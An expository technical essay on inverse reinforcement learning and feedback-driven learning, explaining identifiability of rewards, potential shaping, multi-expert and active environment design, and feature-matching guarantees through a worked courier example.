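# Inferring rewards from fixed demonstrations and learning from the agent's own exploration: what each can guarantee

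## The two ways of learning and what a guarantee means

An AI system can learn what to do from people in two broad ways. It can study a fixed set of demonstrations, infer the goal behind them, and pursue that goal. Or it can act, receive feedback on what it did, and change its behaviour or its idea of the goal. The main formal versions are inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for the first and reinforcement learning for the second. Engineers often combine them, partly because many tasks are easier to show than to describe in a formula.

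The difference affects what can be proved about the result. If a learner infers a goal from demonstrations and receives no more data, any mistake about the goal remains, however well the learner pursues it. Feedback can expose the mistake, but only if it carries information about the goal and the learner tries something that reveals the mistake.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) builds from five parts. A state describes the situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what happens next. An action is something the agent can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, which defines what the agent should achieve. A discount factor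 γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's total reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a policy with high total reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Rewards may also come late. In chess, the result comes only at the end, and the agent must work out which of its moves led to it.

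Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour the learner sees. Behaviour cloning is a simpler alternative in which the learner trains directly on the demonstrator's actions and never forms a reward function. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, and it can fail at intersections the expert never visited. An IRL learner might instead infer a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which it can apply anywhere in the city. This broader use makes inferring a reward attractive, but it also creates a risk, since the learner may infer the wrong preference and apply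 that everywhere too.

The most far-reaching form of the idea is "ambitious value learning", which the essay sequence *Value Learning* defines as giving an AI system the correct utility function (a function that scores outcomes) to avoid catastrophe.

A guarantee in this field means that, if certain assumptions hold, the learned policy falls short of the best possible policy by no more than a stated amount. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, measure the shortfall with the suboptimality gap, which is the best achievable total reward minus the total reward a policy obtains. They calculate the gap from the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. The policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for all pairs, each multiplied by how often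 the policy visits that pair, apart from a constant factor.

The gap depends on the reward function used to measure it. A learner that perfectly optimises an inferred reward has a gap of zero under that reward, but its gap under the true reward, which is the one people care about, could still be large.

### Open and closed loops

Control engineers have long distinguished plans fixed in advance from plans that respond to what happens. In an analogy from the AI alignment literature, a programmer must make a car drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles with no sensors. The programmer would have to predict the weather, the movement of every other car, the friction on every stretch of road and the exact effect of each turn of the wheel, then compute all the commands before departure. This is possible in principle, but in practice small errors would build up until the car left the road. A car with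 sensors doesn't need these predictions, because it can detect that it has drifted and steer back.

Theorems in control theory support this. For many motion tasks, engineers can build a feedback controller that safely reaches its goal despite any disturbance of limited strength, but there is typically some disturbance that makes a plan computed in advance fail.

In the textbook's terms, an open-loop controller chooses its commands from the starting state and the time, while a closed-loop controller also uses the current state. Gammelli and colleagues add that with an exact model, perfect knowledge of the state and no disturbances, the best open-loop plan and the best closed-loop policy produce identical behaviour. In their example of a robot on a grid, both methods follow the same path to the goal in still air. When wind pushes the robot off its predicted path, the fixed list of moves misses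 the goal, but the closed-loop policy still reaches it.

In learning, a fixed set of demonstrations is like the forecast, because the learner uses it to work out what people want in situations that have not yet arisen. Fresh data about the goal is like the sensors. The analogy is imperfect, since the driver knows that the destination is Los Angeles, whereas people may be unsure what they want and may give misleading feedback.

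A policy can be closed-loop even when the learning that produced it is open-loop. Suppose engineers train a robot arm by behaviour cloning and then switch it on. Quartey (2026) explains in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that such a policy responds to new observations as it acts, rather than replaying a stored sequence of commands. If someone moves a cup, the arm can reach for its new position. But the arm's learning is open-loop, because training has ended and no new information about the task reaches it. Quartey notes that this responsiveness does not ensure that the demonstrations covered every situation the arm might face, and in unfamiliar situations one error can lead to the next.

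*A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "closed-loop IRL" in yet another sense, to mean that the demonstrations come from a controller that corrects for noise as it goes. By the usage adopted here, that method is still open-loop reward inference, because it infers a reward function from demonstrations collected beforehand, with no later data about the goal. Closed-loop learning requires that the agent's own behaviour determines what data it receives next.

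*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) compares the two ways of learning using the same type of expert feedback. In its offline setting, the learner has a dataset that a fixed policy collected in advance. In its online setting, the learner picks its own actions and receives expert feedback at each step. The settings differ only in whether the fixed policy or the learner determines the states where feedback is given.

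### A courier with three roads

To compare different kinds of feedback, suppose a courier, the learning agent, must choose one of three roads to a customer. The true value of a trip, counting everything that matters, is 6 on the left road, −5 on the middle road and 10 on the right road. The courier does not know these values, but it has a record of a demonstrator who always goes left and has never driven the right road.

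The demonstrator's policy earns 6 per trip out of a possible 10, so its suboptimality gap is 4. The right road has a gap of 0, and the middle road has a gap of 15.

Now suppose the courier tries the right road. Four kinds of feedback might come back.

| Kind of feedback | What the courier receives | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| What happens in the environment | The road is open and the trip takes 20 minutes | Where the road leads and how long it takes, but not how much 20 minutes matters |
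| The demonstrator's action in a state the agent reached | At a bridge halfway along, the demonstrator advises turning back | What the demonstrator would do at the bridge, but not what driving on is worth |
| A judgement of the agent's behaviour | A dispatcher compares a left trip with the right trip and prefers the right | That right beats left, but not by how much, and nothing about the middle |
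| The true reward or a verified outcome | The number 10, or a signed receipt | The value of the right road, or with the receipt only that the parcel arrived |

Observing the environment takes the least effort of these and is the easiest to overrate. A courier could learn every route and travel time and still lack information about whether its employer cares about speed, fuel or noise. If someone has already told it what matters, the routes and times may be all it still needs to learn.

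Advice in a state the agent reached looks much like an ordinary demonstration, but it provides information that the original record could not. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes demonstrations, which stand alone, from corrections, which improve on a particular imperfect attempt, as when a person pushes a robot into the right position. The courier's demonstrator never crossed the bridge, so no demonstration includes the bridge, and the courier had to go there before anyone could advise it. The advice can still be bad, as it is here, because the demonstrator wants to turn back from the best road.

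Judgements dominate in the training of language models. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) groups rankings and ratings as evaluative feedback. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare a model's outputs. Comparing two complete answers is simple for the person, but the learner has to guess which part of the better answer made the person prefer it, and this gets harder as the task gets longer. In the courier example, the accuracy of the dispatcher's ranking depends on what the dispatcher can see. A dispatcher with both delivery records can rank the roads correctly, but one who shares the demonstrator's habits might prefer the left road because it is familiar.

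The true reward is the most informative of the four, but it is often unavailable outside games and simulations. A verifier is a procedure, such as a test suite or a proof checker, that establishes whether a result is correct. It can stand in for the true reward when the goal is narrow enough to check. The signed receipt, for example, confirms delivery but doesn't show whether the courier drove across somebody's garden on the way.

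None of this helps a courier that never leaves the left road. Even if it received the exact true reward after every trip, it would see 6 each time and never find out about the 10. Gammelli and colleagues make the general point that an agent that always takes the same action in a given state observes only that action's reward. A closed loop therefore needs exploration as well as feedback, but exploration risks losing reward. One trial of the middle road brings −5 instead of the usual route's 6, a loss of 11.

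### Three standards of success

The claim that a method "works" can mean different things. The least demanding is that it matches the demonstrator, which for the courier means earning 6 per trip. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves a result of this type. Its algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Such a result is valuable when the expert is good, but if the courier matches its demonstrator perfectly, the gap of 4 remains.

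Being optimal in the same environment is a stronger guarantee. The courier must earn 10, more than the demonstrator it learned from, on the same roads and with the same customer.

The third standard is to be optimal after the environment has changed. Suppose the council closes the left road. A policy copied from the demonstrator no longer specifies what to do, and the courier must choose between a road worth 10 and one worth −5, neither of which appears in the demonstrations. If the council closes the right road instead, going left becomes optimal, so the copied policy is optimal too. Whether a policy meets this standard can therefore depend on which change occurs.

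Gammelli and colleagues point out that a policy that is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for an agent with a different body, dynamics or abilities. A cyclist's best route through a city may be useless to a van. This is a large part of the case for inferring rewards, because a van given the cyclist's goal could in principle compute its own route. To do so, it would need a reward function that ranks the van's options correctly, including those the cyclist never considered.

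### The argument against open-loop guarantees

The case against expecting optimal behaviour from fixed demonstrations rests on three premises:

1. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations.
2. The demonstrations leave some states and actions unseen.
3. The demonstrator may make mistakes, and the learner does not know which ones.

If all three hold and nobody adds further assumptions, optimising an inferred reward gives no assurance of optimal behaviour under the true one.

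The courier shows why. Suppose the right road is worth 10 in one possible world, as in the example, and 2 in another, with everything else the same. The demonstrator has never driven the right road, so it goes left in both worlds and leaves the same record. A learner with only that record must act the same way in both. It loses 4 per trip in the first world if it always goes left, and 4 per trip in the second if it always goes right. If it splits its trips evenly, it loses an average of 2 per trip in each world. No method of inference can bring the larger of the two losses below 2, because the record doesn't show which world the learner is in. If the right road might be worth 1,000 instead of 10, the possible loss is correspondingly larger.

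New data help only if they would differ depending on which world is real. Taking the right-hand road once and observing the true reward at the end would settle the question, as would an honest comparison by a dispatcher who has seen both deliveries. Asking the demonstrator again at the fork would not help, because the answer is "left" in both worlds.

The learner can instead assume that the demonstrator is optimal. It can then discard the first world, because an optimal demonstrator would have gone right in that world. In this example the assumption is false, and the world the learner discards is the true one.

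Many methods make a weaker assumption, that the demonstrator errs at random and less often when the error loses more reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a standard formula for this, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its reward) and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, so the choices carry no information about the reward. When β is large, the person almost always picks the best option. With β = 1 and the courier's true values, the formula predicts that the demonstrator goes left on about 2 trips in 100 and right on nearly all the others. The actual demonstrator goes left every time, out of ignorance. The formula accounts only for random errors, so a learner that relies on it will conclude that the left road is worth the most, and each further demonstration will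 make it more confident.

Knowing a limit on the demonstrator's error helps somewhat. Kim and colleagues assume each demonstrator has a declared upper bound on its suboptimality gap, and they keep every reward function that respects the bound. In the courier's units, a declared bound of 4 keeps the true values, but it also keeps a reward function under which the middle road is best by 4, so the learner can't yet tell which is correct.

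More data of the same kind would not remove the third premise. Paul Christiano sees a difficulty in finding a policy better than the one the learner is learning from. What he calls the easy version of the problem already grants the learner infinite computing power and infinite data about human behaviour. With that much data, the second premise matters much less, at least for situations that people actually encounter. But the learner must still decide which parts of the behaviour express the goal and which are mistakes.

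Demonstrations can still support a guarantee. Suppose a new demonstrator has driven all three roads and always takes the best one, the record shows its choice in every state the courier can reach, and the roads stay as they are. A courier that copies this record earns 10 per trip, so its suboptimality gap is zero. This guarantee depends on the demonstrator being optimal, the environment staying the same, and the data being complete.

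This result depends on copying. A courier that first infers a reward function and then optimises it needs one more safeguard, because a function that gives all three roads the same value also fits the record perfectly. All three roads would then be optimal, and the courier might break the tie by taking the middle one. It has to break ties in favour of what the demonstrator did, or rule out such reward functions some other way. If the council then closes the right road, even this ideal record doesn't help the courier choose between left and middle. It shows that right is at least as good as either of them, but not which of the two is worth 6 and which is worth −5.

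## Why many reward functions fit the same demonstrations

Infinitely many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, even if the demonstrator is optimal, the learner sees what it does in every state, and the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to each action. Some of these reward functions differ only in their units, which is harmless. Others differ in ways that matter when the environment changes. For example, two reward functions can make the same route optimal today but different routes optimal after a road closes.

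### The feasible reward set

Ng and Russell gave the exact condition for a fit in 2000. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it picks leads to at least as much total reward as any other action would. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as an inequality that must hold for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

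R lists the reward for each state. P_a is a table of the transition probabilities when the agent takes action a, and P_π is the same table for the demonstrator's own choices. Multiplying R by the middle factor, (I − γP_π)⁻¹, gives the total discounted reward that the demonstrator collects from each starting state. The first factor compares the states that the demonstrator's action leads to with those that action a leads to.

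The learner knows everything in this condition except R. That makes it a list of linear inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action, and the feasible reward set consists of all the reward functions that satisfy them. (If the demonstrator may be imperfect, the inequalities loosen and the set grows.)

A two-state example shows how weakly the inequalities can constrain the rewards. A person is either at home or in the park, and at each step can stay or move to the other place. The demonstrator leaves home for the park and then stays there. With γ = 0.9, the total from the park is 10 × R(park), and the total from home is R(home) + 9 × R(park). With these totals, both inequalities in the condition reduce to R(park) ≥ R(home). Rewards of 1 for the park and 0 for home satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0, or −3 and −7.

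A constant reward also fits, for any demonstrator in any environment. If every state has the same reward c, the discounted total from every state is c/(1 − γ). No action leads to a better state than any other, so every comparison comes to 0, which satisfies the inequality. Amin and Singh point out that watching the demonstrator in more environments doesn't help, because someone indifferent to everything could have behaved as the demonstrator did in each one. The learner has to assume that the demonstrator cares about something.

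Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by adding a rule for choosing one reward from the set. The rule gives a higher score to rewards under which the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and it subtracts a penalty for large rewards, so most states get a reward of zero. The rule is a matter of taste, and it can fail. When Amin and Singh set the penalty too high in their experiments, it selected the constant reward of zero in every state.

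### Potential shaping

A constant reward is at least easy to recognise. Potential shaping produces rewards that look perfectly informative. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As an agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the total. The second step adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting multiplies by γ to give γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, and over a long enough path only −Φ(s₀) remains. This amount depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's total changes equally and their ranking stays the same.

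A slightly longer trip for the courier has three states: the depot, a bridge, and the end of the trip, after which nothing more happens. At the depot, the courier can take the direct road, which earns 8 and ends the trip, or the bridge road, which earns 0 and leads to the bridge. Crossing the bridge earns 10 and ends the trip. With γ = 0.9, the bridge route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1 more than the direct road.

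If the potential of the bridge is 10 and the other two potentials are 0, the shaped reward for taking the bridge road is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The shaped reward for crossing the bridge is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and the reward for the direct road is still 8. The totals are still 9 and 8, but the reward on the bridge route now comes from taking the road to the bridge instead of from crossing it.

An optimal demonstrator behaves identically under the true reward and the shaped one, so a learner that watches the demonstrator has no grounds for preferring the true reward. Suppose the learner infers the shaped reward and stores it in the usual way, as one number for each state and action. The table shows the totals when something changes.

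| Situation | Bridge route, true reward | Direct road, true reward | Bridge route, shaped reward | Direct road, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As demonstrated, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| The bridge road becomes a dead end where the trip stops | 0 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| The courier becomes less patient, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

In the second row, the learner drives into the dead end and earns nothing, a loss of 8. In the third, it takes the bridge, a loss of 3. In both cases it makes no inference error and perfectly optimises the reward it inferred.

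### When the ambiguity does harm

The two failures in the table have different causes. Shaping by itself is harmless when only the roads change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 1999 proof that a shaped reward keeps the same optimal policies under any transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same. In the dead-end case, the bridge road now leads to a state with potential 0, so the full formula would give it the correct shaped reward, 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the direct road would be better.

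The problem arises because the learner stores one number per state and action. It calculated the 9 for the bridge road assuming that the road leads to the bridge, but the stored number doesn't include that assumption. Storing a separate reward for each possible next state would not fix this. The bridge road could not lead to a dead end during the demonstrations, so they don't constrain the reward for that outcome.

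Skalse and Abate call this second freedom S′-redistribution. It covers any change to the rewards for individual next states that keeps each action's average reward the same, including arbitrary changes to the rewards for impossible moves. They prove that it rules out any guarantee of good behaviour once the transition probabilities change. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, and the worst-case loss is small if and only if this distance is small. If the probabilities change in even one state, the reward functions that fit the original behaviour always include two that are at distance 1 in the new environment. The same holds if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions never affect what happens next.

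A tiny change in the transition probabilities can be enough to change which action a reward function favours. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance, and we add 1,000 to the reward when the first state follows and subtract 1,000 when the second does. The average reward stays the same, and so does the demonstrator's behaviour. But if the chances shift to 51% and 49%, these adjustments add 1,000 × 0.51 − 1,000 × 0.49 = 20 to the action's average reward, far more than the one-point difference between the courier's two routes.

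These worst-case results show that the demonstrations fail to rule out some terrible reward functions, but a real algorithm might never choose one of those. A preference for small or simple rewards would count against the 1,000s, but not obviously against the courier's shaped reward. The shaped reward has entries of 9, 0 and 8 where the true one has 0, 10 and 8, and if anything it looks simpler.

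Other ambiguities are harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is like switching from dollars to cents. Adding the same constant to every state's reward is also harmless, provided the constant continues after the trip ends. Suppose the impatient courier from the last row of the table, for whom the direct road is worth 8 and the bridge route 5, gets an extra 10 at each step, but only until the trip ends. The bridge route is now worth 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and the direct road 18, so the courier takes the longer route to collect the extra 10 twice.

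### Demonstrators who vary their choices

A learner watching an optimal demonstrator can see which action is best, but not by how much. A less consistent demonstrator can be more informative. An entropy-regularised demonstrator, for example, maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. As with random errors, its choices follow an exponential formula: it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the total it expects after taking that action. With λ = 1, the bridge road's one-point advantage leads the courier to take it on 73% of trips.

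The frequencies give the learner the differences between the totals, so it can tell how much worse the second-best action is than the best. By Skalse and Abate's results, these differences are enough to rank every policy correctly in the environment where the demonstrations took place, as long as the demonstrator behaves this way. An optimal demonstrator shows the learner the best policies, but in nearly all environments it doesn't show the full ranking. If several actions tie for best and the demonstrator shows only some of them, the learner can't even work out all the optimal policies.

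The reward itself still escapes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the learner can pick any number v(s) it likes for each state, and there will be exactly one reward function that makes the observed policy optimal and gives each state the total value v(s):

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over next states)

The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the states the action can lead to. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n free, matching the n values of v.

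If the learner sets every v(s) to zero, the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this trivial reward fits the behaviour perfectly. For the courier, it gives −0.31 for the bridge road and −1.31 for the direct road. It would still favour the bridge road after that road became a dead end, because it only reflects how often the demonstrator chose each road.

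Rawat and Rust's survey covers both IRL and the older economic literature on the same problem. Economists have to deal with it because they often want to predict behaviour under a policy nobody has tried, such as a much lower tax on new cars in Denmark. One common solution is to assume that the reward for one "anchor" action is known in each state, so that the observed choices determine the rest. But a model with the wrong assumed value fits the old behaviour just as well, so a good fit doesn't show that the assumption is right, and the model's predictions for the new policy can still fail.

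### What a second environment adds

Data from a different environment can remove this ambiguity, but more data from the same environment can't. Cao and colleagues consider two entropy-regularised demonstrators who have the same reward function but either discount the future differently or act in different environments. If their discounting or environments differ enough, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant.

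In the courier example, suppose a second, less patient demonstrator uses γ = 0.5. Under the true reward, the bridge route is worth 5 to this demonstrator and the direct road 8, so the demonstrator takes the bridge on only 5% of trips. The learner can now discard the shaped reward, because it predicts 73% for both demonstrators.

The learner can also calculate what crossing the bridge is worth. The difference in value between the two routes is +1 for the patient demonstrator and −3 for the impatient one, and the learner can calculate both numbers from the frequencies. The demonstrators differ only in their discount on the reward for crossing, which is 0.9 for the patient one and 0.5 for the impatient one. So 0.4 times that reward equals 4, the gap between +1 and −3, and crossing is worth 10 more than being at the end of the trip.

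Differing "enough" has an exact meaning. Each demonstrator has its own unknown total for each state, so there are two unknowns per state. Subtracting one demonstrator's equations from the other's gives one equation for each state and action, and these equations must determine the unknowns up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this requirement into a test that a computer can run. The test stacks the transition tables of both environments into one matrix. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1 for n states, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations. They extend the test to three or more demonstrators.

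When two demonstrators share an environment and differ only in patience, Rolland and colleagues reduce the test to whether the actions lead to sufficiently different places. The courier's environment fails this test because only the depot offers a real choice, which gives one independent comparison where the test requires two. The learner found the reward for crossing the bridge, and that the reward for setting out on the bridge road is 8 lower than for taking the direct road. But it could add 100 to the rewards for both actions at the depot without changing anyone's behaviour, because the courier leaves the depot at once and never comes back. If the company later built a road from the bridge back to the depot, a courier with the extra 100 in its reward function would keep returning to the depot to collect it.

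For some features of the world, demonstrations from any number of experts can't reveal how the reward depends on them. Rolland and colleagues prove this for exogenous variables, which change over time in a way that neither the agent nor the rest of the environment affects. Weather is one example, and customer demand may be another. A demonstrator might love sunshine, but none of its choices can bring more of it, so they can't show the preference. This seems harmless while the agent can't affect the variable, but it would matter if an agent gained some influence over demand, since it couldn't learn from the demonstrations whether more demand is good.

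The problem is easier if the learner can assume that the reward depends on a few known features, such as distance and fuel, because there are fewer unknowns to find. The learner also may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts will produce optimal behaviour in a particular third environment. For a company that knows which roads it's about to close, whether a reward will produce optimal routes after the closures is more useful to know than whether it is the exact reward.

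The exact tests assume exact knowledge, but a learner normally has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. A tiny error in one entry can raise the rank of a matrix, so a computed pass may be due only to noise. Rolland and colleagues offer a separate condition for approximate transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues warn that even after a true pass, nearly redundant equations can turn small errors in the observed frequencies into large errors in the reward.

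### Letting the learner choose the environment

So far the learner has watched the demonstrator only in the environments it was given. It can learn more about the reward function by choosing the environments itself. In the courier example, the ideal demonstrator always took the right road, so the learner couldn't tell how the left and middle roads ranked against each other. If the learner closed the right road and watched once more, the demonstrator's choice would show which of the two is better.

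To find out how much the left road is worth, the learner could offer the demonstrator a choice between the left road for certain and a lottery that gives the middle road with probability p and the right road otherwise. If the left, middle and right roads are worth 6, −5 and 10, the demonstrator is indifferent when p is 4/15, or about 27%. The learner can approximate this probability by halving the range of possible values after each answer.

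Amin and Singh build a general algorithm from these two moves, for a learner that can create any environment on a fixed set of states. The learner first pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator choose within each pair, which eliminates half the candidates for the best state in each round. It finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in each remaining state, the demonstrator chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The same environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1, about 20 environments are enough.

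Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange the world so freely, so they also tested a learner that could only add walls to a maze. The maze was a 10 by 10 grid in which one square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. In one maze, an agent that walks straight to the best square reveals little about whether a square it passes on the way is also worth something to it. Blocking the short route to the best square forces the agent to choose between the two squares.

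Each method's score was its largest error on any square. The lowest error from any single maze was above 5, across 100 mazes with a range of penalty settings for each. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes. A learner that picked each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible matched that result after 16 mazes and reached 0.27 after 25.

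Most of the improvement therefore came from using varied mazes, not from choosing them carefully. A fixed dataset could provide that variety without learning in a loop, since demonstrations in 25 random mazes could be collected beforehand. Far fewer reward functions fit demonstrations from varied environments than fit those from a single one. Choosing the mazes carefully still cut the remaining error by almost three quarters, and the random methods appeared to have stopped improving. However, the simulated agent was optimal, and the learner in this comparison saw what the agent would do on every square, so inferring rewards from people in real buildings would be harder.

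Large records of ordinary behaviour may contain useful variety without anyone planning it. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, which learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Trips to different destinations are different tasks, so such a record is much more varied than a record of one courier's daily run. The result is good evidence that IRL can be useful at scale, but it doesn't establish that the system found people's true preferences, because improving routes on today's roads requires much less than that.

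### Learning from surprises

In practice, a learner rarely gets to design its tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh, studies an agent that faces a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has its own reward, which the agent knows, such as a reward for parking a car. The person also has preferences that apply to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbours' cars, and the agent doesn't know these. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what to do. Otherwise the person does nothing. This is already closed-loop learning, because the agent's proposals determine when it receives a demonstration.

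The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball in many dimensions) of possible preferences and acts as if those at its centre were correct. A surprise means that the demonstrated policy is better than the proposed one under the true preferences, although the proposed one is at least as good under the preferences at the centre. The agent can therefore cut the ellipsoid through its centre and discard one side. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains and continues from the new centre. Each cut shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion but never removes preferences very close to the true ones, so the volume can't shrink forever and the surprises must eventually stop.

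Amin and colleagues show that there can be at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) surprises, where d is the number of unknown preference values. This limit holds however many tasks arrive, even if an adversary chooses them. The limit is high, at about 1,065 surprises for ten unknown values and ε = 0.1. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a number of surprises that grows in proportion to d log(1/ε).

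The guarantee covers the agent's behaviour but doesn't ensure that it learns the person's preferences. If the same task arrives every day, the agent copies the first demonstration, causes no more surprises and learns nothing else, so it may err again when a new task arrives. An agent that picks its own tasks can identify the preferences quickly. It offers a known reward for staying in a state, sees whether the person stays or leaves, and adjusts the reward. The number of demonstrations needed to estimate the preferences to within ε grows only with log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states, because one task can test them all at once.

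In an intermediate case, the agent can choose the payments but not the environment. As with the weather, if every available policy leads to the same amount of something, no payment will reveal how much the person values it.

### What remains ambiguous

Even a learner that can choose any environment can't recover the reward exactly. In Amin and Singh's setting, the reward's scale and an added constant stay unknown, and the learner has to assume that the demonstrator isn't indifferent to everything. In the repeated version, the known task rewards fix the scale, so only the constant stays unknown. Neither the scale nor the constant affects what the agent should do, at least if the constant also applies after a task ends.

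Both settings assume that the reward depends only on the current state. If it can also depend on the next state, demonstrations again can't distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping. Changing the transition dynamics doesn't help if every demonstrator has the same discount factor, so the learner would need to observe a demonstrator with a different one.

The learner also has to be right about how the demonstrator makes decisions. Skalse and Abate find that a slight mistake about the demonstrator's discount factor, or about how the demonstrator thinks the environment works, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

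## Matching the demonstrator without identifying its reward

A learner can do about as well as its demonstrator without knowing the true reward function. It needs a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under every reward function it considers possible. If the true reward function is among them, the policy also does about as well under that one.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng prove a guarantee of this kind by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if a car is touching another car and 0 if it isn't. The learner can measure the features but doesn't know the weights. It adds up each feature over a whole demonstration, discounting later steps as usual, and averages the results over all demonstrations. This gives a list of the demonstrator's feature totals, μ_E. Any policy π has its own list,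 μ(π), and its total reward is the weighted sum of those totals:

total reward of π = w · μ(π)

The learner's reward therefore differs from the demonstrator's by w · (μ(π) − μ_E), where w is the list of weights. The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, and Abbeel and Ng scale the reward so that w has length at most 1. If the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two rewards therefore differ by at most ε. The same bound holds for every w of length at most 1.

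The learner doesn't need to see the demonstrator's actions if the features depend only on states. *Lecture 7* (Cevher, 2025) gives the example of learning to drive from a video that shows how the car moves but not what the driver does.

To find a matching policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeats a short loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
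3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, the learner mixes the policies by picking one at random before each run. It chooses the probabilities so that the average totals are as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

Suppose a courier can take a fast road, a quiet road or a ring road, and two features score each trip.

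| Road | Speed | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 1 | 0 |
| Quiet road | 0 | 1 |
| Ring road | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The demonstrator takes the fast road on 60% of trips and the quiet road on 40%, so its average totals are 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for quietness. The learner starts with the quiet road. Its total is 0.6 too low for speed and 0.6 too high for quietness, so it tries a weight of 0.6 on speed and −0.6 on quietness. Abbeel and Ng call this simpler version of step 2 the projection method. The fast road is optimal under those weights. The learner can now match the demonstrator's totals exactly by using its fast-road policy on 60% of trips and its quiet-road policy on 40%, so it stops.

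If the true weights are 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for quietness, the demonstrator earns 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44 per trip, and so does the learner. The learner matches the demonstrator even though the only reward function it ever optimised penalised quietness, which has the larger true weight. The quiet road would have earned 0.8 per trip, so the learner and the demonstrator both have a suboptimality gap of 0.36.

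With k features, the loop ends after at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds, times a logarithmic factor. The number of demonstrations that guarantees a match also grows roughly in proportion to k and doesn't depend on the number of states. For 64 features, 95% confidence and an error of 10% of the largest possible total, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. But in their experiment on a 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, the learner came close to the expert after only a few. A method that copied the expert's action in each state it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations.

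Abbeel and Ng also tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The learned policy resembled the demonstration in all five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, collisions took up about 12% of the demonstration and 13% of the learned driving.

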